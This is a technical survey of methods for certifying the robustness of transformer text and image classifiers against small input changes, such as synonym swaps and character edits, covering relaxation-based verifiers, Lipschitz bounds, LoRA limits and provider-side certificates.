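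Interval methods sometimes give tighter bounds than linear relaxation. GPT-2 small is a text-generating model with twelve blocks and 124 million weights. In its second block, an interval method certified the same property in 26.9% of cases, compared with 0.2% for linear relaxation. The interval method was tighter because it bounded each score as a whole, while linear relaxation bounded the score's 64 products separately and missed how they partly cancel.

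### Choosing between the planes

The lower of the two upper planes would be the best bound at every point, but it has a kink. If a verifier kept both planes for every product, the number of combinations would grow exponentially as it moved through the network. Shi and colleagues therefore always used the first plane. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use a weighted average of the two:

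$$(1-\alpha)\,(\text{first plane}) + \alpha\,(\text{second plane}), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

This is also a plane above the surface. In the numerical example, $\alpha = 3/4$ gives a height of 7 for every $t$, which is closer to the true maximum of 6.25 than either 8 or 10.

Their method, BuFFeT, gives every product its own $\alpha$ and adjusts them all by gradient descent to raise the lower bound on the predicted label's lead over the other labels. It stops as soon as this bound is positive. The network's weights don't change. A version that needs less computation picks one of the two planes for each product by a fixed rule.

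Liu and colleagues trained transformers with one, two, three and six layers on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and on Yelp reviews, and added TinyBERT, a compact four-layer version of BERT, for each dataset. Accuracy was between 80.9% and 83.2% on SST and between 91.2% and 91.5% on Yelp. They set 140 tasks for each of the ten models. Each task allowed the vector of a single word to change, with the absolute changes in its coordinates summing to at most $\epsilon$. They searched for the largest $\epsilon$ that each method could verify.

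With one layer, BuFFeT did about as well as the baseline, the method of Shi and colleagues, on SST and slightly better on Yelp. The advantage grew with depth. With six layers, BuFFeT's certified radius was up to 3.6 times the baseline's in the optimized version and up to 1.8 times with the fixed rule. For TinyBERT, the radius was at most about 2.7 times the baseline's. These figures are maximums, but the optimized version did worse than the baseline in only one of the 1,400 tasks.

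On the six-layer SST models, the optimization took an average of 973.5 seconds, about 85 times as long as the baseline's 11.4 seconds, even though only one word in the text could change. If that word could be replaced only by listed synonyms, running the classifier on every variant would take a fraction of a second.

The standard models in these experiments also use a layer normalization that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. That division made IBP's intervals explode in BERT-tiny. A fine-tuned BERT does include it, so the six-layer results don't automatically apply to the first six layers of BERT.

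### How hard is a single attention head?

Better planes may not be enough, because some of the difficulty lies in the problem itself. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) studied how far a single attention head's output can move in a chosen direction, such as towards the wrong label. Computing this distance exactly is NP-hard if the query and a key can both vary within boxes, even with only two tokens. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every such case in polynomial time.

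The proof relies on the fact that the largest score occurs when each coordinate of the query and key is at one end of its range. The right combination of ends can encode the solution to a known hard problem, dividing the nodes of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Softmax does not contribute to the hardness. Ataei also proves that no polynomial-time method can always get within 1/200 of the output's range once the scores can move by a moderate amount, between 1.12 and 2 in the construction. These theorems concern the worst possible heads, and trained heads may be much easier to verify.

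With listed synonyms, the same head has an exact solution. Fix the word that supplies the query. Each word $j$ then has a score $s_j$ and a value $h_j$ in the chosen direction, and the head's output is the weighted average

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} h_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The output exceeds a number $\lambda$ exactly when

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - \lambda) > 0.$$

Each term of this sum depends on only one word, so the verifier can choose the worst synonym for each word separately and check whether the sum is positive. It tries different values of $\lambda$ to narrow down the true maximum, and repeats this for every synonym of the query's word. For twenty words with five choices each, it needs about 500 scores to cover all 95 trillion variants.

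This only works at the first attention step. After one block, the vector at each position depends on all twenty words, so listing its possible values could take 95 trillion entries. Even within the first block, the worst text for one head may differ from the worst text for another. Adding the twelve heads' exact maxima therefore gives a valid bound on their combined output, but usually not an exact one.

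For continuous sets, Ataei built a relaxation that keeps the attention weights and word vectors linked in one optimization problem. It was tighter than linear bound propagation on every head of GPT-2 small, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Linear propagation loses precision because it bounds each operation using a separate worst-case input, even if no single text could produce them all. This happens with any choice of slopes, so BuFFeT's search can reduce the loss but can't eliminate it. In the numerical example, for instance, no average of the two planes gives a bound below 7.

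These results certify individual attention heads rather than a whole classifier. Ataei changed the normalized vectors that each head reads, so the bounds did not pass through the earlier blocks, where errors build up. The computation is also slow when the query varies. One head that attends to 13 tokens took a median of 382 seconds, and at that rate GPT-2's 144 heads would take about 15 hours for one position.

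### What the BERT-tiny and GPT-2 results cover

Zhang and colleagues analyzed transformers from the word vectors to the final output. Their BERT-tiny has 4.4 million weights and an accuracy of 71.1% on SST-2. They tested it on 100 correctly classified sentences of eight tokens each, letting every coordinate of every word vector change by up to $\epsilon$. For GPT-2 small, the property to verify was that the model's top choice for the next token stays ahead of all 50,256 other tokens. They tested this on 50 texts.

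| Largest change per coordinate | BERT-tiny, label certified | BERT-tiny, attack failed | GPT-2, next token certified | GPT-2, attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 97% | 98% | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 95% | 98% | 40% | 90% |

Zhang and colleagues call these results sound, but the results depend on an estimate. The method replaces the network with a linear approximation around the original input and adds a margin for the approximation error. A proof would need the largest error anywhere in the set. Zhang and colleagues instead measured how much the network's slopes changed at 30 sampled points and multiplied the largest change by 1.5. For GPT-2, they also sampled how far the final vector moved to rule out tokens outside the top 20 candidates.

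A sampled maximum can miss the true one, as it did in an earlier version that used a factor of 1.5 for GPT-2 as well. There, an attack changed the output in two cases that the method had certified. Zhang and colleagues then raised the factor to 2, and their attacks found no more counterexamples among the 450 combinations of input and radius for the two models. But they chose the new factor after seeing the failures, and an unsuccessful attack doesn't prove robustness. The percentages in the table are therefore estimates rather than proven certified accuracies.

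The provable bound on the approximation error was between 75 and 2,000 times as large as the sampled estimate on the four-layer test transformer. Zhang and colleagues take this gap as a sign that their estimate is safe, but it shows at least as clearly how loose the proof would be without sampling.

They also tried α-CROWN, an established linear relaxation method with adjustable slopes, on BERT-tiny. The software didn't support the model's activation function, so they substituted a similar one, and clean accuracy on the test sentences dropped from 100% to 90%. α-CROWN certified nine of the ten sentences at the two smaller radii and eight at the largest. These results rely on bounds without a sampled error term, unlike the percentages in the table, but they apply to a modified two-layer model and very few examples.

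### Balls with no other words in them

A ball around a word vector only helps against word changes if it contains the vectors of other words. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from each of BERT-tiny's 30,522 tokens to its nearest neighbour, using the largest difference in any coordinate. The median distance was 0.106, and the closest pair was 0.030 apart. The largest radius in their tests of the final output was 0.002, a fifteenth of the distance between the closest pair. An attacker who can only type text therefore can't reach anything inside the ball except the original sentence, so the certificate would only matter against someone who can change the vectors directly.

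BuFFeT's 3.6-fold increase in radius is an improvement in the proof method, but the larger radius protects against a synonym only if the synonym's vector lies within it. Extending the radius far enough to include the synonym is difficult. In GPT-2's first block, Zhang and colleagues could certify the most attended token in 70.2% of cases at a radius of 0.001, but in only 9.6% at 0.005.

Verifiers can draw the set around the actual substitutes instead of using such balls, like the box around "films", "movies" and "pictures". This box includes every listed synonym, so a certificate for it covers the attack. This can work after ordinary training. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis*, linear relaxation certified a small, ordinarily trained transformer on most of the test sentences against one real word replacement. The objection therefore applies to the choice of balls, not to linear relaxation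 itself.

Zhang and colleagues also built a set enclosing five paraphrases of a sentence in BERT-tiny, up to 3,500 times as wide as their usual ball. They could certify some properties of the attention weights on this set, but only in the first layer, and they did not certify the final label. Sets that contain real alternative wordings are much larger than the sets for which the results for deeper layers hold.

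### A twelve-layer BERT under synonym swaps

None of these results gives a useful certified accuracy for a fine-tuned twelve-layer BERT when many words can be replaced. Liu and colleagues' deepest models have six layers and simplified normalization, Zhang and colleagues' BERT has two layers, and Ataei's bounds apply to one head at a time. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, but its results rely on sampling and on balls too small to contain other words.

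Even a perfect verifier might not help much. Yang and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier on IMDB reviews and succeeded more than 89.7% of the time, replacing 4.5 words on average. Each successful attack is a counterexample, so no sound method could certify more than about a tenth of those reviews against the same substitutions. Stricter synonym lists would probably raise this limit, because they would allow fewer of the successful swaps.

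Ordinary testing would hardly reveal the problem, because only a small share of the variants change the label. Yang and colleagues found that, for more than 90% of the texts, the model withstood random substitutions with a probability above 0.9.

The average of 4.5 words also limits what a tighter verifier could add. A certificate for a typical review in this experiment could cover at most about four changed words, and perhaps fewer, since the attack may not have found the smallest successful change. Enumeration already handles one or two changes within minutes, so better bounds could certify more of this model's predictions only in the narrow range above that.

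## Can pre-trained weights be altered until the model is certifiable?

A developer who can't certify a fine-tuned BERT could change its weights until a simple proof works, ideally without losing what the model learned in pre-training. The simplest proof uses the Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. Researchers have converted pre-trained image transformers this way, but could certify only the smallest ones. For text, they have trained new networks from scratch.

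### The product of the layers

Suppose a classifier has the Lipschitz constant $L$ and the input moves by a distance $\epsilon$. The vector of label scores then moves by at most $L\epsilon$. The worst such movement lowers the top score and raises the runner-up by equal amounts, which shrinks the lead between them by $\sqrt{2}\,L\epsilon$. No change of size $\epsilon$ can alter the label if the lead $m$ satisfies

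$$m > \sqrt{2}\,L\,\epsilon.$$

With a lead of 4 and a constant of 10, the certified radius is about 0.28. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such a certificate takes only one ordinary run of the model once $L$ is known.

Computing the exact constant of a network is NP-hard, so developers usually multiply the constants of its layers. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, also called its spectral norm, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. ReLU never stretches anything. GELU, the activation function in BERT, can stretch a change by a factor of up to 1.13, according to Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The matrix $H$, which doubled every interval in IBP, preserves length and therefore has a constant of 1. But the product grows quickly when every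 layer stretches a little:

| Largest stretch in each layer | Bound after 12 layers | Certified radius for a lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 1.1 | 3.1 | 0.90 |
| 1.5 | 130 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 0.0007 |
| 3 | 531,441 | 0.000005 |

For comparison, covering all the synonyms in a twenty-word text takes a radius of about 4.5 if each word's vector can move by 1.

Transformers also have skip connections, which add the input of a group of layers to its output. If the layers have a Lipschitz constant of $L$, the sum has a constant of up to $1 + L$. Even layers with $L = 1$, which don't stretch distances, can therefore double the bound. BERT's base version has 24 skip connections, two in each block, so doubling at each one would multiply the bound by about 17 million.

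The product can be much larger than the true constant, because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. For example, one layer might double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the next might do the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

Lowering the constant $L$ doesn't always help either. If a developer halves the weights of the last layer, both $L$ and the lead fall by half, so the certified radius stays the same. To enlarge the radius, the developer has to lower $L$ by a larger factor than the lead. Ordinary training does not optimize for a large ratio of the lead to $L$. Brau and colleagues therefore argue that a better estimate of $L$ is not enough, and that training must also push the decision boundary away from the inputs.

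### The constant of an attention layer

Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved this with an argument that also works for three tokens whose vectors are the single numbers $0$, $M$ and $-M$. Let the query, key and value matrices all equal 1. The first token has a score of zero with every token, so its output is their plain average, which is 0. If it moves slightly above zero, its score with $M$ rises and its score with $-M$ falls, and the average shifts towards $M$. At zero, the output moves at a rate of

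$$\frac{1 + 2M^2}{3}$$

per unit of movement in the first token. This is 1 for $M = 1$, 67 for $M = 10$ and about 6,700 for $M = 100$, so no single number is large enough for every $M$.

On bounded inputs the constant is finite, but it depends on the bound. If $n$ tokens have vectors of length at most $R$, *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) gives an upper limit for one attention head, which Luo and colleagues reproduce in their survey:

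$$\sqrt{3}\,\|W_V\|\sqrt{\frac{\|W_K^\top W_Q\|^2}{d_K}\,R^4(4n+1) + n}.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|$ is the spectral norm and $d_K$ is the number of coordinates in a key. BERT's layer normalization gives every token's vector a length of about 28 before the learned rescaling. If $\|W_V\|$ and $\|W_K^\top W_Q\|$ are both 1, the limit for one of BERT's heads on a text of 128 tokens is about 3,800. Doubling the length of the vectors roughly quadruples this limit, because of the $R^4$ under the root.

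The Lipschitz constant of self-attention tends to grow with text length. *How Smooth Is Attention?* measured this constant around real texts and found that it grew roughly with the fourth root of their length. Around deliberately difficult inputs, it grew roughly with the square root. Making a text ten times as long would therefore multiply the constant by about 1.8 in the first case and 3.2 in the second. Pre-trained GPT-2 did not follow the same pattern.

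Layer normalization keeps the inputs to attention bounded, but its own Lipschitz constant is very large because of the same division that made IBP's intervals explode in BERT-tiny. A transformer with a small provable Lipschitz constant must therefore also replace or remove layer normalization.

Kim and colleagues proposed L2 attention, in which a score depends on the distance between the query and the key instead of their dot product. L2 attention has a finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. For a head of the same size, with all matrix norms at 1 and 128 tokens, their upper bound on this constant is about 17. But the proof requires the query and key matrices to be identical, and BERT's are different. A developer who switches to L2 attention therefore has to discard some of what pre-training put into these matrices and train the model to work without it.

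### What LoRA can't lower

It was unclear how much LoRA's correction $BA$ to a pre-trained matrix $W$ could narrow IBP's intervals, but its effect on the spectral norm has an exact limit. For a correction of rank at most $r$, the Eckart–Young theorem gives

$$\min_{\operatorname{rank}(BA)\,\le\, r} \|W + BA\| = \sigma_{r+1}(W),$$

where $\sigma_{r+1}(W)$ is the $(r+1)$-th largest singular value of $W$. What follows is a derivation from this theorem, not an experiment.

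Let $W$ be a 4 by 4 matrix with singular values 10, 9, 8 and 7. A rank-2 correction can lower its spectral norm from 10 to 8 at best. The correction has no effect on vectors in some subspace of at least two dimensions. The three directions that $W$ stretches most, by 10, 9 and 8, span a three-dimensional subspace. Since $2 + 3 > 4$, the two subspaces share a nonzero vector, which the corrected matrix still stretches by at least 8.

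With twelve such layers, the product falls from $10^{12}$ to about $7 \times 10^{10}$. If the leads stayed the same, certified radii would grow about fifteenfold but would still be far too small to use. Multiplying $W$ by 0.1 would bring its norm down to 1, but a rank-2 LoRA update can't do this because the difference between $W$ and $0.1W$ has rank 4.

A rank-8 LoRA update to a 768 by 768 matrix can't lower the norm below the original matrix's ninth-largest singular value. In a matrix with random weights, scaled to preserve the typical length of a vector, the largest singular value is about 2 and the ninth is about 1.9, so LoRA could lower the norm by only about 5%. Lowering it to 1 would require an update of rank about 300, because about 300 singular values are above 1. Trained matrices often have a few unusually large singular values, which LoRA could remove, but the norm would still be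 at least as large as the ninth.

If a developer applies LoRA only to BERT's query and value matrices, the other four large matrices in each block keep the norms they had after pre-training. Full fine-tuning can change every singular value.

These limits apply to the product of the norms, but not necessarily to the model's true Lipschitz constant. A low-rank correction might rotate a layer so that it no longer amplifies what the previous layer stretched most. That could make the model more robust, but a certificate based on the product wouldn't reflect the improvement.

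### Converting vision transformers

The most direct attempt to convert pre-trained transformers, *CertViT* (Gupta and Verma, 2023), starts from vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as BERT processes tokens. It first replaces standard attention with L2 attention and trains the new attention layers while the rest of the encoder stays frozen.

Gupta and Verma then shrank each layer's weights separately. One step moved every weight towards zero by a fixed amount and set the smallest ones to zero. The next adjusted the layer so that its outputs on training images stayed close to the original ones. The method alternates between these steps and can process all layers in parallel, because each layer has its own inputs and target outputs. Finally, they fine-tuned the whole network to recover lost accuracy. The shrinking step penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute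 values, so it lowers the spectral norm only indirectly.

They applied the method to 14 models pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The perturbation set was a ball with a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an attacker could use up this whole allowance by changing one colour value of one pixel by 14% of its range. The last column follows from the certification rule and shows how large a lead in the label scores each model would need:

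| Model, with parameters before conversion | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, converted | Certified accuracy | Lipschitz constant after conversion | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T/16 (5.7 million) | 63.0% | 57.9% | 21.7% | 10.9 | 2.2 |
| DeiT-T (5.7 million) | 72.6% | 67.2% | 17.3% | 13.6 | 2.7 |
| ViT-S/16 (22 million) | 74.2% | 69.2% | 0% | 72.9 | 14.6 |
| ViT-B/16 (80.5 million) | 78.8% | 73.2% | 0% | 1,720 | 343 |
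| ViT-L/16 (304 million) | 82.6% | 77.8% | 0% | 1.7 billion | 340 million |

Every model larger than the two in the first rows had a certified accuracy of 0%, including Swin-T, which is also called "tiny" but has 28 million parameters. With L2 attention but before shrinking, the constant was about $2 \times 10^{27}$ for ViT-T/16 and about $10^{29}$ for ViT-B/16. Shrinking lowered the constant of ViT-B/16 by 26 orders of magnitude, but its certified accuracy was still 0%. ViT-B/16 has the same number of blocks and the same vector size as BERT's base version.

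Gupta and Verma attribute the zeros to a loose bound that grows with depth and size. That is plausible, since the converted ViT-B/16 still correctly classified 59.3% of 1,000 sampled images under attack. But that figure is only an upper limit on the share of these images on which the model is robust.

The small constants are surprising. ViT-T/16 has 24 skip connections, so for a bound of 10.9, the layers beside them could have a constant of only about 0.10 each on average. It's hard to see how a network with such restricted layers could keep over 90% of its original accuracy, so an independent check of the 21.7% would be valuable.

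The same method worked much better on small convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, it gave a convolutional network a certified accuracy of 69.1%, but a six-layer vision transformer only 33.1%. Their clean accuracies differed by just six points. Attention and skip connections therefore seem to be a large part of the problem, even in models much smaller than BERT.

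### One-Lipschitz classifiers for text

A distance between word vectors doesn't suit typing errors, because inserting one character shifts everything after it. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) used the edit distance, which counts how many characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Their method, LipsLev, bounds every layer of a convolutional network that reads single characters. Random deletions can also give certificates for this distance, without a bound on the layers.

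Inside the network, characters become vectors, so LipsLev needs a version of edit distance for sequences of vectors. It aligns the two sequences to give the smallest total distance, where each matched pair adds the distance between its vectors and each unmatched vector adds its own length. An inserted character counts as one extra vector rather than as a change at every later position. Abad Rocamora and colleagues derived a constant for each layer in this distance and divided the layer's output by it throughout training. In the resulting network, one edit can reduce one label's lead over another by at most 1, so a text with a lead of 2.3 is certified for two edits.

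They trained three versions for each dataset, which measured the length of vectors in different ways. These are the results for the version that certified the most texts against one edit:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.80% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 | 69.69% | 18.69% | 1.83% |
| Fake-News | 98.00% | 91.33% | 75.33% |
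| IMDB | 74.57% | 31.37% | 5.90% |

The Fake-News figures come from only 50 test articles because the methods compared with LipsLev were so slow on them. LipsLev took less than 0.02 seconds per certificate. On AG-News, trying every possible single edit took 29 seconds per text, and trying every pair of edits was too slow to finish.

Exhaustive checking also shows how much of the loss comes from a loose bound and how much from a fragile model. On AG-News, 62.07% of the texts stayed correct under every single edit. The network was fragile on about 13% of all texts, which it classified correctly when unchanged but misclassified after at least one edit. The bound was too loose to certify another 23%.

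The constraint lowers clean accuracy considerably. On SST-2 sentences held out from the training set, the same small network reached 86% to 89% accuracy with ordinary training, but none of its predictions had a certificate. The constrained versions reached 63% to 67%, compared with 55.7% for always giving the more common answer. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried a penalty on the constant instead of a strict limit. With a weak penalty, the network stayed accurate but had almost no certificates, and with a strong one it gave nearly the same answer for every text.

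A network that starts from random weights must also use the labelled examples alone to learn what words mean, and even how to recognize them from their characters. A pre-trained encoder already contains much of this knowledge. BERT reaches about 91% on IMDB after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 74.57% here. The lack of pre-training can't explain the whole difference, because on SST-2 the constraint alone lowered the small network's accuracy by about 20 points.

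Moving LipsLev to BERT would require a bound for the tokenizer as well as for attention. BERT's tokenizer can split a misspelled word into several pieces, so one edit may replace one token with three others. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list the lack of a Lipschitz constant for tokenizers among the obstacles. Models that read single characters avoid this step, but the researchers note that transformers do poorly on character-level classification.

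### Transformers limited from the start

If pre-trained weights are too hard to repair, developers could enforce a Lipschitz limit during pre-training. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues did this for models that generate text in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025). After every training step, they limited the norms of the weight matrices. They also removed layer normalization, scaled down the attention scores and changed the skip connections. In a model with $N$ layers, each skip connection keeps $(N-1)/N$ of the input and adds $1/N$ of the layer's output, so a layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1 no longer doubles the bound.

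This worked well at a small scale. A model with about two million parameters, trained on Shakespeare's works, had a bound below 2 and predicted 60% of the next tokens correctly. The results were very different for a model with 145 million parameters, somewhat larger than BERT's base version, which Newhouse and colleagues trained on text from the internet:

| Largest norm allowed | Lipschitz bound | Next tokens predicted correctly |
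|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% |
| No limit, standard design | None | 39.4% |

The model in the third row also needed four times as much training text as the others. Its bound is useless for certification, since a lead of 4 would give a radius of about $10^{-264}$. The model probably never comes close to this worst case. The largest activation Newhouse and colleagues observed in it was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard model. But small activations on ordinary text don't prove that the model resists an attack.

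The low accuracy of the model with a bound of 10 might come from the training method or from the bound itself. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, offer some evidence that the architecture is not the cause. They designed a transformer in which a token's output moves no further than the token itself, as long as the rest of the text stays the same. When the rest changes, a second finite constant limits the effect. They proved that, on a bounded set of inputs, such transformers can approximate any function with the same two limits. But the theorem doesn't show that training would find the right weights, or that a function with such limits can predict text well. An attacker who swaps many words for synonyms also changes the text around each swapped word, so a certificate would depend on the second constant, which can be much larger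 than 1.

A pre-trained language model with a small enforced bound does exist, but it predicts barely half as many tokens correctly as the standard model. Newhouse and colleagues tested it on text prediction, not as a classifier. As of October 2026, no competitive model of this kind appears to be available for fine-tuning. Furuya and colleagues note that much of the work on certified transformers with Lipschitz limits is in vision.

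LoRA would suit such a model much better than it suits BERT, because it would only have to keep the norms small instead of lowering them. If every matrix starts with a norm of 1 and the correction has a norm of at most 0.05, the new norm is at most 1.05. Over twelve layers, that raises the bound by a factor of at most 1.8.

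## Can the guarantee be placed before or after a pre-trained encoder?

Most developers start from a pre-trained encoder that has no useful Lipschitz bound. They can leave it unchanged and put the guarantee in the head or in a step that simplifies the text before encoding. A proof about the head alone guarantees little about sentences. Simplifying the text gives BERT an exact guarantee against a fixed list of misspellings, but lowers its clean accuracy by about ten points. If the encoder runs as an online service, its provider can also supply part of the proof, but this requires an encoder pre-trained for robustness.

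### Verifying only the head

With a linear head, the predicted label's lead is $a^\top v + b$, where $v$ is the encoder vector. If $v$ can move anywhere in a box, IBP's lower bound on the lead is exact, because one corner of the box gives that lead. If $v$ can instead move up to a distance $R_F$ in any direction, the lead stays positive as long as $R_F$ is less than the original lead divided by the length of $a$. For example, a lead of 4 and a length of 5 give a radius of 0.8.

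A head with a hidden layer is harder to verify, but it is still tiny compared with BERT. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, trained heads with 128 hidden ReLU units and about 4,200 weights. The inputs were 30-coordinate vectors derived from the frozen encoder Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT designed to place sentences with similar meanings close together. Each ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a complete verifier can split the problem into cases in which the whole head is linear. There can be up to $2^{128}$ cases, but within a small box most units never switch, which rules out nearly all of them.

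The heads had to recognize medical queries and questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. Casadio and colleagues drew regions around the vectors of the positive training sentences and tried to prove that the head labels every point in a region as positive. Some regions were cubes that extended 0.005 or 0.05 from a sentence's vector in every coordinate. Others were boxes around the vectors of a sentence and several rewordings of it. The rewordings of the questions about machines changed single words, for example by deleting one or altering a tense. A language model called Polyjuice reworded the medical queries.

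Casadio and colleagues also rotated the axes to follow the directions in which the sentences vary most. For example, a box drawn along the usual axes around the points $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ has an area of 1, but it shrinks to a line when one axis follows the diagonal.

To see whether the regions contained any other sentences, they generated 144,500 new rewordings of the robot questions and 11,209 of the medical queries, and counted how many of the vectors fell inside a region. These are the results for heads with ordinary training and an incomplete verifier, ERAN:

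| Region | Robot questions: regions verified | Robot questions: new rewordings inside | Medical queries: regions verified | Medical queries: new rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, 0.005 in each direction | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube, 0.05 in each direction | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around a sentence and its rewordings | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
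| One box around nearly all positive sentences | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

The smallest cubes are easy to verify, but only 10 of the 11,209 medical rewordings fell inside one. A cube ten times as wide contains many more rewordings, but in 30 dimensions it also has $10^{30}$ times the volume, and the proof has to hold for all of it. A region's shape also affects how easy it is to verify. ERAN verified ten times as many of the boxes around medical rewordings as of the larger cubes, even though the boxes had on average 200 times the volume.

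A complete verifier, Marabou, raised the share of verified boxes from 1.80% to 11.69% for the robot questions and from 50.09% to 61.57% for the medical queries. Adversarially training the head, with attacks that searched each box for misclassified vectors, raised the shares Marabou verified further, to 45.12% and 82.24%. Clean accuracy fell by only about one point on each task, to 92.37% and 93.49%. Simply adding the medical rewordings to the training data lowered the medical share from 61.57% to 38.22%.

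Another verifier, αβ-CROWN, proved 88.41% of the same medical boxes for the same head. Marabou is a complete verifier, so it should find every proof that exists if given enough time. It presumably ran out of time on some boxes, and Marabou's percentages may understate what can be proved about these heads.

### From vectors back to sentences

A verified box guarantees a positive label for any text whose vector falls inside it. But we can't run the encoder backwards to list those texts, and most vectors in the box don't correspond to any text. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between vectors and sentences the embedding gap.

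The guarantee covers the rewordings that define the box, but a developer could check these without a verifier by running the classifier on each one, which takes seven runs for a sentence and six rewordings. The proof also covers the rest of the box, where only the few points that come from real sentences matter. It can fail because of a vector that no sentence produces, even if the classifier labels every real rewording correctly.

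More than half of the new rewordings of the robot questions fell outside all the boxes. A developer has to run the encoder on a rewording to find out whether it is inside a box, and the head can then simply label it.

The share of rewordings inside the boxes also counts those in boxes that no verifier could prove. If the rewordings were spread evenly over boxes that didn't overlap, about 22% of the new robot questions and 25% of the new medical queries would be in a box verified with the best heads. These estimates are rough because real boxes can overlap and some contain more sentences than others.

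Sentences with the wrong meaning can fall inside a box too. Casadio and colleagues had the language model Vicuna rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which leaves out the question of whether the listener is human. If the encoder places this sentence in a verified box, the proof guarantees the wrong label.

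To certify a text against every allowed rewording, a developer needs a region that provably contains the encoder's output vectors for all of them. If there are only a few rewordings, the developer can run the encoder on each one, but can then check each prediction directly and doesn't need the region. Synonym lists produce trillions of variants, too many to run one by one, so finding the region requires computing bounds on the encoder's outputs.

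### A certificate from the encoder's provider

Some developers can't compute those bounds because they don't have the encoder's weights. They send each input to an online service and get its vector back. *REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023) studies this arrangement, mainly with image encoders, and describes three difficulties for a client who wants certificates.

Methods that pass bounds through a network need its weights. Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input, doesn't need the weights but requires many queries. In these experiments, it took 25 queries for each training image and 100,000 for each test image. Its certified radii are also smaller than they could be, because the client can't train the encoder to handle noise.

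Qu and colleagues solve this with a second type of query. The client first computes how far the image's vector can move before the label might change. The rule for a linear head gives this distance, $R_F$, directly, and verifiers or smoothing can find it for larger heads. The client then sends the image and $R_F$ to the provider, which returns a radius $R$ such that no change to the image smaller than $R$ can move the vector by $R_F$ or more. Together, the two steps prove that the label stays the same for every change smaller than $R$.

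The provider finds $R$ by trying different values. For each candidate, linear relaxation gives the lowest possible change $L_i$ and the highest possible change $U_i$ in every coordinate of the vector. The candidate is safe if

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \max(L_i^2, U_i^2)} < R_F.$$

For example, suppose the vector has two coordinates and $R_F = 0.6$. With a candidate radius of 0.2, the coordinates can change by −0.3 to 0.2 and by −0.1 to 0.4. The formula gives $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$, which is below 0.6, so a radius of 0.2 is safe. With a radius of 0.3, the ranges are −0.5 to 0.3 and −0.2 to 0.6. The formula then gives 0.78, which is above 0.6, so the provider can't guarantee a radius of 0.3 and tries 0.25 next. Halving a starting range of 0 to 10 in this way 14 times determines $R$ to within 0.001.

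This design still requires bounds on the encoder, but the party that has the weights computes them. The encoder in the experiments was small enough to bound, with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer for images of 32 by 32 pixels. Qu and colleagues estimate that the computation grows with the cube of the number of units in the largest layer, so doubling the size of every layer would make it take about eight times as long.

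Splitting the proof in two loses some precision. The distance $R_F$ does not distinguish between directions, although the head may be sensitive to changes in only a few. On CIFAR-10, Qu and colleagues obtained an average certified radius of 0.157 when they bounded the encoder and head together, as a client with the weights could, and 0.138 with the two queries. The radius also fell by between 10% and 12% on two other image datasets.

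### A robust encoder is still necessary

The size of $R$ depends mostly on the encoder. Qu and colleagues therefore recommend adding a penalty to the pre-training loss: the product of the layers' spectral norms, which limits how far the encoder can stretch a change in the image. They pre-trained encoders on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 training images in 200 categories, and trained heads for three other datasets. The table gives the average certified radius when the client used linear relaxation on the head:

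| Dataset for the head | Ordinary pre-training | Adversarial pre-training | Pre-training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.138 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.258 |
| STL-10 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.090 |

The penalty made the radius 8 to 29 times as large as ordinary pre-training did. Adversarial pre-training barely helped, although it trains the encoder to give an attacked image nearly the same vector as the original. Even the largest radius in the table, 0.258, is small. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, moves each one by just over 1 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A heavier penalty also lowers accuracy on unchanged images.

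For smoothing, the client added noise to the vectors instead of the images, so it needed only one query for each training image and two for each test image. The provider's computing time fell from about 74 seconds to 1 second per test image.

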